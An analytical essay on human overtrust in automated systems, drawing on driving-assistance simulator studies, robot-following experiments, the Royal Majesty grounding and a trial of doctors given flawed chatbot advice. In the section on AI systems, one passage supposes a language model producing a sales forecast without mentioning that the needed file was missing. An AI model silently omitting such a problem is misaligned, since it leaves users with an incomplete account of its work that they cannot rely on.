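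Some evidence suggests that drivers adapt to systems that rarely act. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 1997 study by Sagberg and colleagues in which drivers with anti-lock brakes left shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead. It also cites a 2020 study by Reinmueller and colleagues in which drivers with an adaptive collision warning let the time to a possible collision shrink further. Both findings show that people can rely on an emergency system's protection in ordinary driving, but neither establishes that the drivers overtrusted their systems.

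Trust may also spread from one system to another. Inagaki reported Itoh's suggestion that trust in a function that operates often could affect trust in one that operates rarely in the same car. A driver who has watched ACC slow her car many times may well assume that the car's emergency braking is just as good. If so, rarely seeing emergency braking would do little to protect her from overtrusting it. Inagaki was more guarded in 2010 than he was later. He expected overtrust to be less frequent in emergency systems than in everyday ones, and said the question needed careful study.

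Kinosada, Kobayashi and Shinohara (2020), in *Trusting Other Vehicles’ Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving*, studied drivers' trust in other cars' emergency braking rather than their own. Participants drove a simulated car without assistance at 60 km/h through crossings without traffic lights. At each crossing, another car approached from the right. In a learning session, ten of the twelve approaching cars drove through without slowing, which taught participants that other cars rarely gave way.

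The experimenters then told participants that the cars at one series of crossings had automatic emergency braking and the cars at another did not. They showed a film of the system preventing a collision. None of the cars actually had the system, and all stopped short of the crossing in the same way. Participants who kept their speed would reach each crossing slightly before the other car, so braking was a voluntary precaution.

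In the first experiment, experienced drivers braked at 57% of crossings when they believed the other car had emergency braking and at 55% when they believed it did not, which is no clear difference. But among the 19 drivers who had braked at least once in every condition, the belief delayed braking by about 0.13 seconds (95% credible interval 0.01 to 0.25). Novice drivers in a second experiment also braked about equally often in both conditions (62% and 63%), and among the 15 whose timing the experimenters could compare, the belief delayed braking by about 0.15 seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 2.5 metres in 0.15 seconds.

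The novices also rated their agreement with seven statements about emergency braking, such as that it would completely prevent collisions. Drivers whose trust was one standard deviation above the average braked about 0.31 seconds later when they believed the other car had the system, a delay equal to about five metres of travel. For drivers whose trust was one standard deviation below the average, this belief made no difference to when they braked.

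These results are weak evidence against Inagaki's conclusion. The link with trust is based on 15 people, who filled in the questionnaire after the drive. One of its items was about wanting to own a car with emergency braking even if it was expensive, which isn't a belief about what the system can do. The drive also took place in a simulator, so nobody's life was at stake, and Inagaki's argument depended on that danger.

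More tellingly, most participants said they had hardly changed their driving. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much they had deliberately changed it at an average of 2.2 in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second. Kinosada and colleagues suggest that the delay may have been too short for drivers to notice. Inagaki defines overreliance as a decision, but it is much easier to imagine a driver braking a fraction of a second late without deciding to than choosing to risk her life on a braking system.

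### Risk compensation, complacency and automation bias

Kinosada and colleagues interpret the delay as compensation, meaning that drivers took less care because the other car seemed safer. Risk compensation is taking more risk because something has reduced the danger, and it doesn't require a mistake about the system. A driver may know exactly what anti-lock brakes do, watch the road carefully and choose to follow more closely because he can now steer while braking hard. This gives up some of the added safety and may be unwise, but he doesn't overtrust his brakes, and he would learn nothing new from being taught their limits.

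It is uncertain how much drivers compensate for assistance systems. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios report two studies in which drivers using ACC paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards. But Piccinini and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in ACC users' speed or in the gap they left. Vollrath and colleagues (2011) found that ACC users did not do more side tasks, although they reacted late in critical situations.

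Complacency is a failure to monitor a system as much as one should. Itoh distinguishes it from risk compensation by intention, since a complacent person's vigilance lapses without any plan to take more risk. Consider an operator on a night shift who knows that a pressure gauge sticks about once a month and that he ought to check it every hour. He gets bored and checks it twice a night. He is complacent, but his estimate of the gauge is accurate. (Researchers dispute how to prove complacency in practice, because they first need a standard for how much checking is enough.)

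Some definitions of complacency bring it close to overtrust. In 1976 Billings and colleagues defined complacency as self-satisfaction that leads to a lack of vigilance, often because of an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly. That assumption is overtrust, but overtrust can occur without a lapse of vigilance. All four drivers who crashed in Itoh's 2012 simulator experiment were awake, undistracted and looking ahead.

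Research on cockpit checklists by Mosier and colleagues in 1992 defined automation bias as people deferring to an automated system when the information in front of them conflicts. That definition is more useful here than the one in *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, which describes automation bias as thinking that technology is more capable than it really is. Their definition would make automation bias nearly the same as overtrust.

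Suppose a pharmacist knows that her prescription-checking program is right 95 times in 100. The program approves a dose that the patient's notes show to be dangerous. She reads both carefully and follows the program. She has given the notes too little weight, even though she knows how reliable the program is and has checked its answer. One could reply that she overtrusts the program about this prescription. Whether Itoh's condition (i) applies to her depends on whether prescriptions that conflict with the notes count as a separate situation, in which the program's success rate would be much lower.

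People can also become dependent on a system without making any of these errors. One of the 60 Australian drivers whom Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed said that his wife could no longer reverse-park properly when a garage lent her a car without a rear-view camera. She had apparently lost a skill, but nothing suggests that she overestimated the camera. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios concluded that over-reliance was common among the drivers, but some of the behaviour they describe, like hers, can be explained without a mistaken belief.

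### Following a robot that has failed

Experiments with robots are harder to classify. In one by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, making mistakes on the way that were more obvious in some versions of the experiment than in others. While the participant completed a questionnaire behind a closed door, the experimenters filled the hallway with smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the participant came out, the robot pointed away from the route they had taken in, and its directions conflicted with an emergency exit sign.

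Ninety-five per cent of participants followed the robot or stayed beside it. Some followed it even though a member of staff had earlier apologised, saying the robot was "broken again", and told them how to reach the room without it. Most participants said afterwards they had thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody could or would have programmed it to lead people astray.

Aroyo and colleagues present this as a case of overtrust, and the participants' explanations support that reading. Their belief that nobody would program a robot to mislead people is very close to Inagaki's overtrust in purpose. But people who have done something odd may look for a respectable reason afterwards. Smoke and an alarm leave little time to think, and a person might reasonably suppose that a robot stationed in a building has information about which exits are blocked, even if it has trouble finding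 meeting rooms. The 95% figure also combines those who followed the robot with those who stood near it, and some of the latter may not have known what to do.

Salem and colleagues came closer to separating trust from behaviour. Their robot behaved erratically for some participants, then made odd requests of everyone, some of which involved damaging property or giving away private information. Participants carried out most of the requests. Those who had seen the faults rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing as the others to do what it asked.

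If the participants had complied because they trusted the robot, their compliance should have fallen with their trust. Perhaps they were being polite, or trusted the experimenters to keep the robot from doing any real harm. The result doesn't rule out overtrust, however, because trust can fall and still be too high. For example, a participant who at first thought the robot almost infallible might see it make mistakes and still think it was right nine times in ten, when it was right only half the time.

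The experimenters' presence can't explain the results of a study by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and people on their own did so about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen participants suspected that it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. These 13 evidently had some doubt about the robot's safety, but they may have thought a bomb very unlikely or found it awkward to refuse. Letting it in was probably a mistake in either case, but it was overreliance in Inagaki's sense only if they misjudged the danger.

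In 2018, Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard proposed defining overtrust as misunderstanding the risk of an action because one underestimates how likely a robot is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, or both. One of their examples is the robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a child to walk. Children may overlook its limits, and their parents may be too emotionally invested to judge the risks well.

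Itoh's definition doesn't account for how severe the harm could be. Parents might know exactly how often an exoskeleton lets a child fall, but think a fall would cause only bruises when it could break a hip. According to Wagner and colleagues, these parents would overtrust the device. None of Itoh's conditions would apply to them, because they don't expect the device to do anything it can't.

The definitions can also diverge when two errors cancel out. Suppose a delivery robot damages one parcel in a hundred, at a cost of $1,000 each time, so the expected loss is $10 per parcel. A customer believes it damages one in a thousand, at a cost of $10,000 each time, which also gives an expected loss of $10. She meets Itoh's condition (i) because she thinks the robot is more reliable than it is. It is unclear whether she overtrusts it under the other definition, since she underestimates the chance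 of failure but is right about the overall risk.

Wagner and colleagues' definition suits decisions about whether to use a machine, where the severity of a harm matters as much as its likelihood. It is less useful for improving the machine, because it doesn't separate Itoh's three types. Aroyo and colleagues report that participants in a 2020 workshop on overtrust in robots struggled to agree on a definition. They settled on expected performance that exceeds a system's actual limits, but they also considered reliance essential. If reliance is essential, a driver who wrongly believes that ACC will stop for a queue does not overtrust it until she acts on that belief. On Inagaki's and Itoh's accounts, she already overtrusts it, and someone could still correct her belief before she reaches the queue.

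## Not noticing malfunctions

In Itoh's first type of overtrust, condition (i) of his definition, a user overestimates a system's chance of success in at least one situation it was designed to handle. Suppose an adaptive cruise control (ACC) loses track of one in every thousand moving lorries it follows. A driver who thinks it never loses one overtrusts it, even if she knows it won't stop for a queue of traffic.

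Overtrust is a belief about failures in general, whereas missing a failure is a single event with many possible causes. A driver who underestimates how often her adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails may still notice when it loses track of a lorry, because she happens to be looking ahead and sees the gap closing in time to brake. Another driver, who knows the true failure rate, may miss the same failure because he is checking his mirror. Investigators usually learn of the missed failure first and then have to work out, if they can, what the driver believed.

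Itoh linked this type of overtrust to reduced vigilance. His 2012 simulator experiment couldn't test the link because the ACC never malfunctioned, so the evidence has to come from other machines.

### Three ways to fail

A firm might use a program to read the amounts on suppliers' invoices and enter them in its accounts. If the program stops, the clerk in charge knows at once that something is wrong. If it gives a wrong output, such as entering a supplier's phone number as the amount, an invoice for a few office chairs may come to five billion dollars, and she will probably catch the error if she glances at the screen. But the program may also fail silently, entering $617 for $671 without any warning, so that the screen looks just as it does after a correct reading.

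A silent failure is often a wrong output that looks right, but it can also be a missing output. For example, a smoke alarm with a flat battery is as silent as a working one when there is no fire.

The clerk learns from a crash that the program can fail, but a silent misreading looks to her like another success. If she never compares the entries with the invoices, she could carefully count every failure she sees and still think the program far more reliable than it is. Silent failures are therefore a likely source of the first type of overtrust, even when the user isn't careless.

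What counts as a malfunction isn't always obvious. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) discusses how the concept of automation failure becomes problematic as people draw wider boundaries around the system. If a dirty scanner blurs an invoice and the program misreads it, the program may have done as well as any program could, but the scanner and program together have failed. Condition (i) compares a user's belief with a true success rate, so applying it requires specifying which system the rate describes.

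### When checking pays

Suppose the program misreads one invoice in fifty without warning. Each misreading costs the firm $100. Checking an invoice by eye costs $1 of the clerk's time and always reveals any error.

Without checks, the firm loses an average of 0.02 × $100 = $2 per invoice. A check costs $1, so the clerk should check. If she believes the failure probability is only 0.005, she expects a $1 check to save just $0.50, so she doesn't check. Her overtrust then costs the firm an average of $1 per invoice. Checking breaks even when the failure probability equals the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents, which here is $1 / $100 = 0.01.

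Now the supplier improves the program, and the true failure probability falls to 0.005. The clerk's belief is correct and she is right not to check, but she still misses every error.

| True failure probability | Clerk's belief | Does she overtrust? | Does she check? | What happens to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | No | Yes | She catches them |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes | She catches them |
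| 0.02 | 0.005 | Yes | No | She misses them, at a net cost to the firm |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | No | No | She misses them, but checking would cost more |

In the second row, the clerk overtrusts the program, but her mistake is too small to change what she does. In the last two rows, she behaves exactly the same way, so someone watching her work could not tell which row she was in.

Itoh's main remedy for this type of overtrust is to make the system more reliable. In the example, a more reliable program leaves the firm better off, even though more errors go unnoticed. At a failure probability of 0.02, a well-informed clerk checks 10,000 invoices at a cost of $10,000, and no error gets through. At 0.005, she checks none, and about 50 errors reach the accounts at a cost of $5,000.

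Real checks are less dependable than this one. If the clerk spots only 40% of the misreadings she looks at, a check at the original failure rate saves $0.80 on average but costs $1. She would then be right to stop checking, even though she knows the program fails one time in fifty.

Checks also provide information about the error rate. A clerk who initially believes the rate is 0.005, and therefore never checks, cannot discover silent errors herself. A short trial doesn't help much. If the true rate is 0.02, she has about a 36% chance of checking 50 invoices without finding a mistake, and she would need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

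### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had been too quick to call operators complacent, since a missed failure doesn't show that the operator monitored badly. Even an operator who divides her attention among several instruments in the best possible way will sometimes be looking at one when another goes wrong. To show that she was complacent, researchers would need to work out how often she should have looked at the instrument and then show that she looked less often.

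Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they wrote that calling an operator complacent amounts to blaming her for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in poor design.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They had to step in whenever the automation missed a fault. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the missed faults, compared with about 80% for those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When participants had only the engine gauges to watch, they did well with either kind of automation. So they could notice the faults, and their performance depended on how they divided their attention.

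It is harder to say whether they divided their attention badly. The experiment counted the faults people detected, but by Moray and Inagaki's standard it should have counted how often they checked the assistant. A person with two other tasks and a fairly reliable assistant has good reason to check it less often, just as the clerk has good reason to ignore most invoices once the program improves.

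*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies the missing standard by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty under the model. This is evidence of real complacency, at least if the model's penalties are accurate.

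The best strategy doesn't depend on reliability here, although it did for the clerk. Hers changed only because the failure probability crossed the break-even point of 0.01. Had it risen from 0.02 to 0.05, she should have checked every invoice in both cases. The break-even point might be different in a model with different costs, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks.

Researchers have also directly recorded what people look at. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, operators of a simulated spacecraft's life-support system received automated diagnoses of its faults. Operators tended to look at fewer readings than they needed to verify each diagnosis. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey relied on this kind of evidence to defend complacency as a real phenomenon.

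Moray and Inagaki's argument seems right, but an operator can overtrust a system without being complacent. The clerk who wrongly believes that the failure rate is 0.005 is acting sensibly given her belief. She isn't lazy or inattentive, and it would be unfair to call her complacent, but she does overtrust the program.

The defence also depends on how much harm an error could cause. Skipping a check is reasonable when errors are rare and do little harm. If an error could wreck a ship, an easy check is worth making unless failure is extremely unlikely.

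### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how a ship with so much navigation equipment came to be 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was.

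The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at about noon the day before. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition, and the ship's logs suggest he was right. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the antenna of the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver came loose. The cable ran across an area where people sometimes walked, but investigators couldn't establish what had pulled it. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading but doesn't account for sideways drift. For the rest of the voyage, an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off its track.

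The receiver's warning was easy to miss. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one.

Two other safeguards failed because the equipment makers had made different assumptions. Raytheon had designed the receiver to mark its data as invalid when it lost the satellites, but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read those marks. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver with no satellite position to send blank data or a position that didn't change. The autopilot therefore treated the dead-reckoned positions as valid.

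The autopilot also did its own dead reckoning and compared the result with the GPS position. If the two differed by more than 200 metres, it sounded a loud alarm. This check was sensible as long as the GPS position came from satellites. After the cable came loose, both positions came from dead reckoning and used the same compass and speed measurements, so they agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted miles off course.

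The officers' hourly routine had the same flaw. They marked the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to match the electronic display.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which found its position independently of the GPS by using radio stations on land. It was giving the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 17 miles that evening. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., said that he thought of Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. But he could learn that the GPS had failed only by noticing two small sets of letters or checking the Loran-C.

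Several other clues appeared that evening:

- At about 6.45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target just where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck, and he couldn't confirm it by eye because of the glare from the setting sun.
- From about 8.30 p.m., lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Red lights of that kind stood on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
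- The next buoy never appeared. The second officer told the master that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- A few minutes after 10.10 p.m., a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship ran aground at 10.25 p.m.

A shallow-water alarm could have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but it was still set to zero metres, the harbour setting, instead of the three metres usual at sea.

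By the logged times, the crew sailed for about 33 and a half hours without noticing the failure, which the NTSB gives as more than 34. (Lee and Seppelt's "over 24 h", which many readers will have met first, is an understatement.)

### What the officers believed

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated equipment as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. It concluded only that the officers "may have believed" that three and a half years of reliable GPS service had made a second source of position unnecessary.

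The officers knew that the GPS could fail, because they had often seen it lose its signal for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". When that happened, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's position alarm usually went off. On this voyage the map stayed still and the alarm stayed silent. The officers probably took this to mean that the GPS was working. If so, they overestimated how likely they were to be alerted when it failed.

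The NTSB described this as a primary/backup inversion, a term from a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry. The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of trouble and the alarm was the backup, but the officers had come to rely on the alarm alone. The NTSB also suggested that the officers might have learned to ignore the letters because the letters appeared every time the signal dropped out.

How to classify the officers' overtrust depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole bridge installation and its job is to show the ship's position or else raise an alarm, it malfunctioned, and officers who thought such malfunctions rarer than they were meet condition (i). If the system is only the position alarm, it worked as designed, comparing two positions and finding no difference. The officers' mistake was then to expect it to detect every loss of the satellite signal, which belongs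 to Itoh's second or third type. Lee and Seppelt similarly observe that one can treat the grounding as a technical malfunction or as a failure to design the bridge around the people who used it.

Moray and Inagaki's defence applies to only part of what the officers did. It is hard to blame them for missing a one-second chirp in another room, and the NTSB thought the ship probably wouldn't have grounded if the automation had been properly integrated with its operators. But the defence doesn't excuse their failure to check the ship's position against the Loran-C receiver. Suppose that check would have taken $10 worth of an officer's time and prevented a loss of $7 million. It would have been worthwhile if the chance of an undetected error was greater than one in 700,000, even ignoring the danger to the passengers. Three and a half good years couldn't justify confidence that the chance was lower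 than that. The second officer also had the lookouts' reports, which took him no effort to obtain.

### A robot that feeds the cat

An accident can't show whether a run of success makes people check a machine less, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done with a less reliable one. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, tried to observe overtrust as it developed. They asked 110 people, mostly students or people with an academic background, to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot.

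On each day of the imaginary holiday, participants chose between a day trip into the jungle, which meant watching videos with interesting facts, and a boring car ride to a village from which they could check on the cat and call for help if necessary. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then, in the fourth, failed on three days in a row.

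The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. Before the holiday, half of the participants saw a video of the robot preparing food successfully and half saw it prepare food badly. Independently, half read enthusiastic customer reviews and half read disappointed ones. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 at the start and end of each week.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
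| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Participants' trust rose most in the first week, and they checked less often as it rose. By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58.2%) had died. Checking every other day would have saved the cat. The average participant came close to that in the first week but fell well short by the third.

At the start, trust averaged 6.5 among people whose video showed the robot succeeding and 3.5 among those whose video showed it failing. After one good week, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews made a smaller difference, which disappeared after the first week. A week or so of personal experience apparently mattered more than either the video or the reviews. Neither had a clear effect on the number of checks or on whether the cat survived.

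The cat was imaginary, so participants only had to imagine the guilt of losing it. They said they had behaved much as they would in real life, but people are not always good judges of that. Pet owners lost slightly fewer cats than people without pets (51% against 63%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that people might have chosen differently with a real pet at risk.

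A larger problem for this question is that the study had no group whose robot failed occasionally. The fall in checks fits the explanation that success increases trust and trust reduces checking, and the trust ratings support it. But without that comparison, the study can't rule out that some participants checked less because they were bored with the car ride, whatever they thought of the robot.

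Whether the participants overtrusted the robot in Itoh's sense is also debatable. Ullrich and colleagues use "overtrust" for any case in which people use a machine beyond its capability or reliability, whatever their reason, but condition (i) requires a belief that failures are rarer than they are. Nobody told the participants how often the robot failed, and after 21 flawless days a low estimate was reasonable. Ullrich and colleagues mention the objection that their design was "unfair", since almost anyone would trust a machine with such a record. They reply that real technology often works well for long periods and fails only rarely. That is true, but it shows only that a failure can surprise a sensible person.

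Unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty, the participants knew exactly how long the cat could last without food. They could have worked out from this how often to check, without estimating the robot's reliability, but most of them still lost the cat.

### Wrong answers from AI systems

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, produce many silent failures. A wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, so a user may have to check another source to tell them apart.

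A randomised trial with doctors gives some idea of how well professionals notice malfunctions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The experimenters offered half of the doctors recommendations without errors, and the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

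Doctors given the error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice evidently misled some doctors, or at least failed to help them, despite their training. The trial can't separate these two effects, because it had no group without AI advice. A doctor who spotted an error and ignored the advice would still have had less help than one who received correct advice.

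The result also doesn't establish overtrust. A doctor may follow a wrong recommendation because she thinks the program almost never errs, or because she knows it errs quite often but can't see what is wrong with this answer. To distinguish these cases, experimenters would need to ask doctors how often they expected the program to be wrong. They would also need to consider the program's true error rate carefully, since a program that errs in half of its cases, as this one did by design, is much worse than most that doctors would choose to use.

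A language model can also fail silently by leaving something out. Suppose someone asks it for a sales forecast, but the file with last year's figures is missing. If the model produces the forecast without mentioning that it couldn't find the file, the user has to discover the gap herself. Researchers could count how often a model leaves out such a problem, but the count wouldn't measure how many users would have found the gap.

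A chatbot's error rate also doesn't measure how many people overtrust it. Suppose a chatbot gets one in ten practical questions about voting wrong. Some voters who receive a wrong answer will check it with their election office, and others will already know the right one. A voter who expects the chatbot to get one in ten such questions wrong doesn't overestimate its reliability, even if she acts on a wrong answer. To find out how many voters overestimate it, researchers would have to ask them how often they expect a chatbot to be wrong, give them answers with a known error rate, and record which answers they check.

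## Trusting a system outside its designed conditions

The second type of overtrust, condition (ii) of Itoh's definition, is expecting a system to work outside the conditions it was designed for. A system that works faultlessly within those conditions can still fail when a user takes it beyond them.

People who knowingly use a system beyond its limits don't necessarily overtrust it. Suppose a carmaker designed a lane-keeping system for motorways, and an owner uses it on a country road. She overtrusts it if she expects it to work as well as it does on a motorway. If she knows that it may lose the lane at any bend, and steers with both hands for that reason, she may be unwise but she doesn't overtrust it. The car's record of where she switched the system on would be the same in both cases.

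The system may follow the painted lines of the country road quite well. But condition (ii) depends on what the system was designed for, so an owner who expects it to cope there overtrusts it even on days when it does. That is strict, but it suits a safety analysis, because the designers haven't vouched for how the system behaves outside the designed conditions. The owner can also have a long run of successes there, and each one will seem to confirm that the conditions don't matter.

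### Itoh's driving experiment

Itoh looked for this kind of overtrust in a simulator experiment published in 2012. Six women and six men aged 26 to 55 took part. All drove daily, and all but one had held a licence for more than ten years. On each of four days, they spent about an hour driving a simulated car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) along a nearly straight expressway. Itoh asked them to drive safely and to use the ACC as much as possible.

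Every drive ended at the tail of a traffic jam. The adaptive cruise control worked between 5 and 100 km/h, so the driver always had to bring the car to a complete stop. The system could brake at up to 0.25 G, could not detect stationary objects, and never malfunctioned. The six scenarios differed in what the vehicle ahead did before the jam.

| Scenario | What the vehicle ahead does | What the ACC can do | Drives per person |
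|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop from 50 km/h | Brakes at 0.1 G | Slows the car in time | 5 |
| Gentle stop from 100 km/h | Brakes at 0.1 G | Slows the car in time | 37 |
| Firm stop from 100 km/h | Brakes at 0.2 G | Slows the car in time, close to its limit | 18 |
| Emergency stop from 100 km/h | Brakes at 0.35 G | Brakes as hard as it can, which is too little | 7 |
| Hidden queue from 50 km/h | Changes lanes and reveals stopped traffic | Nothing | 2 |
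| Hidden queue from 100 km/h | Changes lanes and reveals stopped traffic, after a 20-minute drive | Nothing | 1 |

The ACC handled 60 of each person's 70 drives. Itoh told the drivers that its braking had a limit but not what the limit was, and he told them nothing about its reliability or about stopped vehicles. The simulated car gave no warning when the ACC reached its maximum braking. A real car might give one, but Itoh didn't want drivers simply to react to an alarm.

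The emergency stop tests the second type of overtrust. The car in front brakes at 0.35 G and the car behind at 0.25 G. If both start braking from 100 km/h at the same moment, four seconds later the car in front is doing 51 km/h and the car behind is doing 65. The car in front needs about 112 metres to stop and the car behind about 157. The gap between them was shorter than this difference of about 45 metres, so the driver of the car behind had to step in.

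Three drivers crashed once each in 84 emergency stops. Drivers hit the hidden queue in none of the 24 drives at 50 km/h and in one of the 12 drives at 100 km/h. Driver 11, who hit the queue, said afterwards that they had expected the ACC to slow the car to some extent, which Itoh counted as a misunderstanding of the system's purpose.

Itoh judged how late the drivers braked with a measure that other researchers had tried out on real roads:

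Risk feeling = 1/THW + 4/TTC

THW (time headway) is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. TTC (time to collision) is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind another car and closing at 5 metres per second, has a headway of 2 seconds and a time to collision of 8 seconds, so the risk feeling is 1/2 + 4/8 = 1. If the gap is 20 metres and the driver is closing at 10 metres per second, the risk feeling is 1/1 + 4/2 = 3. In ordinary traffic, drivers tend to brake before the risk feeling reaches 2. Itoh called a drive a near miss if the risk feeling was already above 2 when the driver braked.

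### The ripple effect

Two of the twelve drivers never came to trust the ACC and braked as soon as they saw the car ahead slow down. Most of the others let the ACC do more of the braking in gentle stops as the days went by, which was sensible because it could handle those stops. Itoh wanted to know whether they would also come to rely on it in stops it couldn't handle.

Itoh expected drivers' trust to extend beyond what they had seen the system do, through the ripple effect. When a driver sees the adaptive cruise control (ACC) succeed at gentle braking, she thinks it more likely to succeed at firm braking, and then at emergency braking, where she has no evidence that it will work. Itoh had seen something similar in his 2003 experiment with a simple process-control task, but it was unclear whether it would happen in a task as realistic as driving.

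Several results fitted this idea. The three drivers who crashed in emergency stops had also braked later than the others in gentle and firm stops. Across the experiment, drivers' speed when braking in an emergency stop correlated with their speed when braking in the firm stop before it (r = 0.54), so either speed accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other.

Itoh also estimated each driver's willingness to rely on the ACC by dividing the speed at which the driver braked (in km/h) by 100 and subtracting the result from 1. A driver who brakes at 90 km/h scores 0.1, and one who waits until the car has slowed to 20 km/h scores 0.8. He calculated the index from the last gentle, firm and emergency stops on the fourth day. By his estimates, reliance in easier stops carried over to harder ones more strongly among the drivers who crashed.

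The index works better for comparing two drivers in the same kind of stop than for comparing different kinds of stop. Suppose a driver always waits four seconds before braking. If the ACC is slowing the car at 0.1 G, she brakes at about 86 km/h and scores 0.14. If it is slowing the car at 0.25 G, she brakes at about 65 km/h and scores 0.35. The higher score makes her seem more willing to rely on the ACC in the harder stop, although she waited just as long in both.

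After a crash or near miss in an emergency stop, drivers also braked earlier in the next several emergency stops and in the next firm stop. Driver 11, who had no such experience, let the ACC slow the car until it switched itself off in almost all of the gentle stops, braked later and later in the emergency stops, and then hit the stationary queue on the last drive of the experiment. Itoh thought that the three drivers who had crashed earlier might also have hit the queue if their crashes had not made them more careful.

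### How strong the evidence is

Four crashes are too few to conclude much from. The difference between the two hidden-queue scenarios, for example, may be due to chance. If the true crash rate in these scenarios were one in twelve drives at both speeds, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no crashes in 24 drives.

Itoh also grouped the drivers by whether they had crashed, and then found that those who crashed had braked later. But people who habitually brake late are more likely to crash, whatever the reason for their habit, so the difference doesn't show that success with the ACC caused the late braking.

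His statistical test overstates how much evidence he had. For gentle stops he reported t(442) = −4.6, where t compares the difference between two groups with the scatter in the data. The degrees of freedom, in brackets, are the number of observations minus two. He said he compared the three drivers who crashed with seven others, leaving out the two who always braked at once. Ten drivers with 37 gentle stops each would give 370 observations and 368 degrees of freedom. The reported 442 matches 444 observations, or 37 for each of the twelve drivers. If the test did include the two most cautious drivers, they would have widened the gap between the groups.

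The larger problem is that one person's 37 stops are not independent of each other. Suppose half of the variation in braking speed comes from lasting differences between drivers. By a standard correction, the 444 stops would then be equivalent to about 23 independent ones, and the t value would fall from 4.6 to about 1.1, which is well within the range of chance. The figure of one half is only a guess, but any substantial difference between drivers would weaken the result considerably.

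Lasting differences between drivers could also explain the correlation of 0.54. A nervous driver would brake early in both firm and emergency stops, and a relaxed one would brake late in both, even if trust didn't spread from one kind of stop to the other. Itoh gave everyone the same drives in the same order. A direct test of the ripple effect could give one group many gentle stops and another group very few, then compare how they handle their first emergency.

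The change in behaviour after a crash is better evidence that experience in one situation affects behaviour in another, because the same drivers were observed before and after it. But a crash may make people more alert, as Itoh suggested, without changing what they think the ACC can do.

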